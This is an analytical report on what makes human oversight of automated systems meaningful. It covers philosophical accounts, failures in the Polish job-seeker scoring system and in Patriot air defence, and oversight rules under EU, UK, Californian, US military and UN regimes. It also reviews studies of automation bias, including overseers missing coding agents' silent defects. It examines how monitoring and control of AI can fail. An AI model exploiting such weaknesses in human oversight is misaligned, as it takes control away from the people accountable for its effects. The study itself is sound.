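Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look instead at the individual overseer. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

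- *Causal power*: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
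- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer is fully responsible for what happens, but the oversight is ineffective because the overseer lacks fitting intentions.

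A system can satisfy one account and fail the other. The car in its own lane may be under meaningful human control although it has no overseer. Conversely, a system that tracks the wrong things may have an excellent overseer who catches its mistakes. The four conditions also do not guarantee a good result, since an overseer who is able and willing to prevent harm can still miss something. Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by how much it actually reduces harm, so they would rate the oversight lower for that miss.

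### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any single formula can fit every weapon and every use. They adapt roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale and propose the two levels with the most human control as the default. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

| Level | Division of work | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
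| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Targets planned in advance, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive systems that stop incoming shells and rockets |
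| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Levels 2 and 3 are both human-in-the-loop designs, but Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 3 only as an exception. They don't spell out why, though one plausible reason is that a person has to compare several targets to choose one, but can approve a single target without thinking about it.

The exceptions would be if-then rules that set the level of human control according to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. An ability to learn, circle in search of targets or operate in a swarm would count in favour of more human control, because it makes the weapon harder to predict.

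The British military made this kind of adjustment with its Brimstone missile. An early version could search for targets by itself inside an area its operator had marked out. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

### Poland's job seekers

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a scoring system that the Polish government introduced in 2014 in its job centres, which operated in almost 350 towns and cities. The system used 24 pieces of data about each unemployed person. Eight came from registration, including age, gender and disability. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers.

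The computer then assigned the person to one of three profiles. Between 2% and 5% of people were in the first profile and needed little help. About two thirds were in the second and could apply for many kinds of assistance. Around 30% were in the third, which covered people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, the job centres offered this group little.

Clerks could accept or refuse each result, and early statistics indicated that they refused just under 1 in 100. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that they were careless. But AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80%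 wanted the system changed. It seems very unlikely that the same staff had examined 99% of the results and found them right.

On Sterz and colleagues' account, the clerks had causal power, because a refusal changed the result. Lack of time reduced their epistemic access, since a clerk who cannot consider a case doesn't know whether the profile fits it. Fear of repercussions is harder to classify. When overseers have to file a report after every override, and so let through outputs they would otherwise change, Sterz and colleagues treat this as a problem of intentions. That sounds harsh on clerks who were protecting their jobs, since the fault lay largely with managers, who had made it risky for clerks to make the right choice for the applicant.

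Whether the system tracked the relevant reasons depends on its purpose. It did badly if the aim was to match help to people's needs. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile, with less chance of assistance. But if the aim was to steer scarce money towards people likely to find work, the system may have tracked the ministry's reasons quite well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who disagree about which values a system should follow will also disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons.

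Tracing failed more clearly. The labour ministry originally intended the score as advice, with clerks making the final decision, but in many job centres the clerks left it to the computer. The ministry could therefore hold the clerks responsible, while they could attribute the decision to the score. Applicants could not easily demand an explanation from either. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the algorithm's logic was confidential and that its scoring rules became public only after a court judgment. Applicants also had no right to challenge the computer's decision or to demand that a person intervene.

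By both accounts, control was not meaningful where clerks simply accepted the score, but the remedies differ. The four conditions suggest giving clerks more time and protecting those who override the score. Tracking and tracing suggest that the ministry also had to decide what profiling was for and who would answer for it. Neither remedy was tried. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified what data the system used, and the government abandoned it the following year.

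### Seconds to veto a missile

Air-defence crews have far less time than a clerk. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. One was the American Patriot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and, about a week later, a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members in total.

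The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado did not respond to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and the Patriot crew fired on the decision of a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training.

Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto an attack, but the UK Ministry of Defence found that this crew had about a minute. That is still very short, but it suggests that time was not the only problem. The Army already knew that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in exercises. It treated misclassification as a software problem that it would soon fix, and did not make these weaknesses clear to the crews. Because it trained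 crews to trust the system, the lieutenant would have had little reason to doubt the screen even with ten minutes to decide.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how a Patriot missile hit the F-18. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18. Keeping the launchers on standby had added a human approval step, and the officer gave that approval without realising it.

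In both cases the people had some causal power and apparently wanted only to do their job, but they lacked epistemic access. Bode and Watts divide this into three requirements that they want international law to adopt: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. Self-control was also in doubt. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

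The Patriot also failed at tracking, in the same way as the classifier that looked for snow. It responded to how an object flew, which is only a rough guide to whether the object is an enemy missile.

The answer is less certain for tracing. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said Hawley had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley was not in command, and the commanders did not understand the problem. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition also covers people who are "in the position to understand", and the Army's leaders arguably were, since Hawley had raised the matter with Army developers. This wording makes it easier to hold leaders responsible after a disaster but does less to prevent one, because people who could have understood a danger but didn't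 will not act on it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a mere veto for defensive systems. Their examples include Israel's Iron Dome, although Human Rights Watch described its operator as having to approve each launch. The Patriot of 2003 would not have qualified for control by veto alone, because their rules also take account of any friendly forces and civilians nearby and require trained operators who can make sense of the machine's output.

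Bode and Watts are more pessimistic. They argue that militaries have gradually come to accept a minimal human role in air defence as normal, and that this could lower the standard for other weapons. Their study shows that a formal veto guarantees very little, but it cannot show how often operators stop a mistaken attack, because they chose cases that ended in disaster.

### Who takes the blame?

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight, and both crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

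The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The clerks in Poland had a similar fear that they would get into trouble if they overrode the computer and someone later objected.

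The nearest person is sometimes to blame, though. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board, and Iranian officials attributed it to human error. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors for authorisation. Bode and Watts think the operator was blamed for failures of design and organisation. But they also cite an expert who thought the plane's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have shown that it was an airliner. The case for blame is stronger in the Tempe crash, because the safety driver could have seen the danger but was watching television.

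Sterz and colleagues' conditions help separate such cases. If an operator lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control through no fault of their own, blaming them is unfair. If they had all three, they are responsible, but so is anyone else who had them. One party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so blaming the driver in Tempe does not excuse Uber.

Some blame may also be useful because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, people who expect to answer for a decision may take more care over it. But the case of the Polish clerks shows that the same expectation can discourage people from overriding a machine.

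The *responsibility gap* is the opposite worry, that nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers first raised it about machines that learn, whose makers cannot fully predict their behavior. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a legal version, which arises because international criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. After an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the commander, the manufacturer and the programmers may each show that they had a limited role and could not have foreseen the attack. Nobody might then be guilty of an act that would have been a war crime if a soldier had committed it.

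Roff and Moyes reply that a weapon is a tool, and that a commander who uses one should answer for its use. Where existing rules fall short, states could extend ideas such as dereliction of duty or strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Roff has elsewhere compared autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers would answer for failing to train and care for them properly.

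Such rules always make it possible to hold someone liable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that blame without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Strict liability seems better suited to compensating victims than to convicting anyone of a crime. Closing the gap in this way also risks creating a moral crumple zone, because an organisation that needs a person to hold responsible can simply station someone beside the machine.

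Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves propose preventing the gap by making sure, before anyone uses a system, that some person understands it and accepts responsibility for it. On this view, a responsibility gap is a correctable fault in how people design and deploy a system. Correcting it may substantially limit the system's use. The US Army would have had to keep the Patriot out of automatic mode until its commanders understood what that mode did.

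Assigning a person to oversee a machine may not even make them feel responsible. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but tracing depends on people recognising that they will have to answer for a system, and they seem less likely to recognise this when their role gives them no meaningful choice.

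### Is the phrase too vague?

In 2018 China told a UN expert group on autonomous weapons that concepts such as meaningful human control were "rather general" and needed clarifying. Experience with the Patriot supports this. According to Hawley, American air-defence systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials and developers considered it met even if there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A vague requirement can therefore also create a false sense of security.

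Roff and Moyes answer that "meaningful" was meant only as a placeholder, and that policymakers must specify what kind of control they require. Sterz and colleagues defend some vagueness as deliberate, because a factory robot may need a stop button while a tool that ranks university applicants may need only a person who can disregard its ranking. Both replies are reasonable, but a regulator still needs a way to tell when a system lacks meaningful human control.

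Among the proposed standards for meaningful human control, Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules are the easiest to check. An inspector can establish whether a weapon circles in search of targets and, if it does, whether a person chooses each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require weapons to give operators information they can understand and reasons for a proposed attack. In 2019 they thought most weapons based on deep neural networks could not do this.

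Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn tracking into requirements for the machine and its surroundings, such as separate lanes for self-driving cars. They apply tracing through training, licensing and research into whether people can do what a design requires of them. For a car with assisted cruise control, this would mean collecting evidence on whether drivers take over when they should.

Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that concern the individual overseer, including training, exhaustion and time pressure, and indicate which of the four conditions each one affects. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research into job design to relate the conditions to the overseer's daily work. For example, a stimulating task helps people stay attentive, and a chance to master the job improves their knowledge. The paper is less convincing on causal power.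 It suggests that overseers who identify with their role see their contribution as meaningful, but an overseer can feel useful without a working veto.

None of this work defines how much control is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave that question open, and Roff and Moyes regard it as a political choice. This is a limitation, but the law also requires "reasonable care" without giving a number, and courts work out its meaning case by case. Clear failures can be identified without a precise threshold. For example, the Army could have shown Patriot crews a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled as a missile, and counted how many fired.

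## What do laws and official policies require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight so far. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that employers use to hire, assess and dismiss people. Suppose a warehouse company buys a program that scores its workers and recommends which ones to dismiss, and the company appoints a manager to oversee the program. The provider must design the program so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the program's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the program, specify measures for the company to carry out, or do both.

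In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must supply the program in a way that enables the manager to do five things:

- Understand the program's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The manager should know, for example, that scores fall when a conveyor belt breaks down.
- Remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.
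- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 31 could be a ranking against other workers or a predicted chance of missing a target.
- Decide not to use the program in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the program with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a simple tool needs less. The duty on automation bias is also mild. The manager must be able to stay aware of the bias, but neither the provider nor the company has to show that this awareness changes what the manager does, so a warning on the login screen might be enough.

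Article 14's list does not require the manager to approve the system's decisions. A program that sent dismissal letters by itself could comply if the manager could understand it, reverse its decisions and stop it. The article therefore allows human-on-the-loop designs for most high-risk systems, although data protection law makes it difficult to automate dismissals this way.

### Two people for a face match

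Article 14 requires approval in one case, *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only confirms that you are who you claim to be. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

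The requirement that two people verify each match "separately" is important. If each checker misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if the second checker sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and goes along with it, the figure stays close to one in ten. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result, which can show that two people confirmed a match but not whether the second one looked at the photographs.

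The two-person rule also has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of the technology. Other parts of the Act still prevent the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match, so some human check remains.

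### The deployer's duties, and when they begin

Article 26 requires the warehouse company to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The company must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, and keep the program's logs for at least six months if the company controls them. If it has reason to think the program poses a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

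"Authority" and "support" address problems like those of the Polish job-centre clerks, who could refuse a computer's profile but lacked time and feared their supervisors. A company that gives its manager an override button and then reprimands them for using it would have trouble showing that the manager had authority. But Article 26 doesn't specify how much time a manager should have for each case.

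None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the deadline is 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system used in a listed sector is high-risk, so some will never have to comply.

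The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it did broaden the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Companies may therefore find it easier to run automated bias checks well before they have to appoint an overseer.

### When is a decision automated?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a dismissal clearly does. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the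 decision.

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities ruled out the crudest way around the word "solely", which is to have someone click "confirm" on every dismissal. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

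The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score had been calculated, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

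SCHUFA's argument resembles the Polish labour ministry's position that its profile was only advice to clerks. After the ruling, how people use a score matters more than how its supplier describes it. However, the ruling doesn't say how much reliance is enough. A bank that refuses loans in almost all cases of a poor score relies on it enough, but a court would find it harder to decide a case in which the bank overrides a third of poor scores.

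### British and Californian tests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of Britain's post-Brexit version of the GDPR. Under the new provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it lets the government do so by regulation, including by specifying kinds of cases that do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

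The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules count a human as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

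Suppose the warehouse manager receives a list of twenty low scores, looks at nothing else and dismisses all twenty workers. In California this doesn't count as human involvement, because the manager didn't review other relevant information, such as a worker's sick leave. In Britain the heavy reliance on profiling counts against the company, but a tribunal would have to weigh it with everything else. In the EU the company would have to show that the manager's involvement was more than token, and after SCHUFA the supplier of the scores might also be responsible for an automated decision.

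The consequences differ even more. In the EU, the company can't lawfully dismiss people this way unless one of the exceptions applies. In Britain it generally can, if it doesn't rely on sensitive data such as health records, tells the workers, and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. California requires notice beforehand and usually a chance to opt out, but the business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if workers can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Britain and California therefore allow human review to come only after the automated decision, and only if the worker asks for it.

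### Weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The best-known national policy, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires that people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the 2023 version was still the basis of the review process in summer 2026, and that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition.

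The directive refers to judgment, not control, and according to a primer by Congress's research service, no one has to control the weapon manually. People can exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. This is similar to the Dutch position on planning an attack, and the same objection applies, that civilians may arrive after those decisions are made.

The directive's more concrete parts require a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing, so a weapon that reaches those limits and gets no response may not continue its attack. The Pentagon must also test weapons in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised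 weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks still need testing but are exempt from the senior review, although systems of this kind have shot down friendly aircraft.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would fill in some of what the directive leaves open. Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how they selected their targets. The committee also wanted to prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In the same draft, it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it evidently saw the safeguards as a condition for expanding their use.

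Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026, their expert group adopted a report with a set of elements for a possible agreement. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers weapons and components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target and causing death without intervention by the person operating them. Read literally, this would include a weapon that normally waits for approval but also has an automatic mode, as the Patriot did. Sari worries that the definition could also cover parts of a loose network of sensors and computers simply because they can contribute to an attack, and that nobody may know in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

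An earlier draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The July version required human judgement and control and set out four practical measures for achieving them, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for target selection that was adequately predictable and reliable, which the ICRC considered essential to making human control meaningful. The ICRC objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and that negotiators had dropped a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other objects can stop being military targets, as when a bus that carried troops in the morning is full of civilians by the afternoon. After the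 expert group adopted its report, Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

In November the convention's members agreed to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but the decision doesn't yet require any army to do anything. Experts have two years to prepare a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The members left open whether the rules will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the US and Russia. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the members hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

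### What Trump and Xi agreed

The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that "SI", the administration's term for superintelligence, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

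The two statements don't quite match. One requires humans to be "involved" in any military decision, while the other bars AI from being autonomous in "major" ones. That could leave AI free to act by itself in minor decisions, with a person involved in some looser way. Bessent didn't define "involved" or "major", and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

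Very little of this is in writing. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's version. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that isn't specific to weapons. The narrower understanding that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024 was better documented, because the White House's written account said both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

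### Official guidance on AI agents

A coding agent that deletes old branches falls outside most of these rules. It isn't a weapon, it doesn't normally make decisions about individuals, and ordinary programming isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The same agent would come under Article 14 if a company used it to screen job applicants, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose.

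In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to require a person's approval at defined checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Under this approach, an agent could edit a file without asking but would need approval to delete a shared branch. The framework also notes that approvers get tired and come to trust the system too much. It recommends training them to recognise common failures, adding automated monitoring, and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works.

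### The rules compared

| Regime | Who must be able to do what | When | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Trained overseers with authority can understand, interpret, override and stop a high-risk system | While the system is in use | The provider's technical documents and the system's logs |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two competent people separately confirm a match | Before anyone acts on it | Logs naming the people |
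| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority and competence can change the decision, or the individual can obtain human intervention | Before the decision, or after it where an exception applies | The organisation's own records of the human role |
| UK Act of 2025 | A person is meaningfully involved, or the individual can obtain human intervention | Before the decision, or after it on request | No specific proof; the extent of profiling is one factor |
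| California's rules | A person can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Before the decision, or on appeal | The business's own risk assessment |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Mainly in design and planning, and when a weapon reaches its limits | Realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, senior review |
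| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | People can approve or reject an agent's important actions | At set checkpoints | Regular audits of the oversight |

The Geneva decision and Bessent's statement are missing from the table because neither specifies who must be able to do what.

### Can an automated control replace the person?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check its training data for bias and make the system accurate and robust. It must also provide for human oversight under Article 14, even if the system passes a bias test. The Pentagon's directive likewise requires both testing and human judgment, and Singapore recommends automated monitoring alongside human approval.

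California comes closest to accepting a well-functioning tool in place of a person. An employer that uses automated technology solely to assess whether applicants can do a job doesn't have to offer them an opt-out or a human appeal, provided the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception applies to allocating work and setting pay. A bias test is an obvious way for an employer to show that it qualifies, though it isn't formally a substitute for a reviewer. New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias audit.

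In Britain, the government can declare what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could in theory have a similar effect if a minister decided that a lightly supervised process qualified.

Where no rule requires human oversight, a company can rely on an automated control alone. Anthropic could replace step-by-step approval with a permission classifier in Claude Code because ordinary coding falls outside Article 14 of the AI Act, though that does not settle whether the change was wise. The Act's list of high-risk uses is based on a system's purpose, so an agent with access to a company's production database may not need a human overseer, while a program that ranks applicants for a summer job does.

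### An ability that nobody has to test

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the Act has no equivalent requirement to test the people who oversee them. The warehouse program's provider might have to document that the program wrongly recommends dismissal in 3% of cases, but the company using it wouldn't have to find out how many of those errors its manager catches. The technical documentation must assess the oversight measures the system needs, but a description of the override button and the training course could be enough.

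A regulator could take a stricter view of the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. If the manager approved all twenty dismissals in a minute, it would be hard to argue that the oversight was effective, whatever the manual said. But this argument would probably come up only after someone complained, and Article 14 sets no target miss rate for companies to meet beforehand. Lawmakers had some reason to leave one out, since a reasonable rate for a medical device would make little sense for a hiring tool.

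California's test has the same weakness. A reviewer must "know how to interpret" the output, but the business doesn't have to test how many wrong outputs the reviewer corrects. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, organisations should record how much a person is involved and at what stage, which shows more about whether someone was present than how well they did the job. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about AI once someone is looking it over. Rules that require only that a person be able to intervene make that mistake easier.

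Weapons policy puts more emphasis on testing, because militaries already test their equipment. The Senate committee's draft would go further by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Analysts could eventually use it to learn how often operators stopped a mistaken attack. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for that year would have cut the office's funding by two thirds.

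## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

The AI Act sets no miss rate for human overseers, but researchers have measured several. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct. Two contained a bug that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The other two passed the check but contained a silent defect, so they broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

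Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, a miss rate of 61%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of participants who caught the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

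Research on automation, much of it older than AI agents, offers four reasons for results like these: people defer to machines, their attention lapses, they miss rare things more often than common ones, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

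In the best-known recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced.

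Those figures probably overstate the problem in a real clinic, where an AI system that was wrong on 30% of cases would soon be withdrawn. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how the radiologists would have done without one.

In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's opinion on whether a ligament had ruptured and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 errors in 8,000 assisted readings, and in 132 of those errors (45.5%) a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. Ordinary changes of mind between readings explain few of these errors, because clinicians who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong and less than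 1 time in 200 when it was right.

The 45.5% is less alarming than it sounds, because it is a share of the few errors that remained. The AI corrected 833 mistakes, more than six for each one it caused. More worryingly, all 20 clinicians who were interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

Missing alerts can mislead people as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people may search less carefully where a machine has raised no alarm.

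Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This supports the AI Act's requirement that two people verify a face match separately, since one person's mistake could mislead the other.

Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scans that the AI had wrongly marked as "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time with or without the AI.

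### Attention and rare errors

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described in 1983 applies to displays on which very little happens. A coding agent instead produces a long stream of activity, nearly all of it harmless, and there is less evidence on how well people sustain attention when monitoring that.

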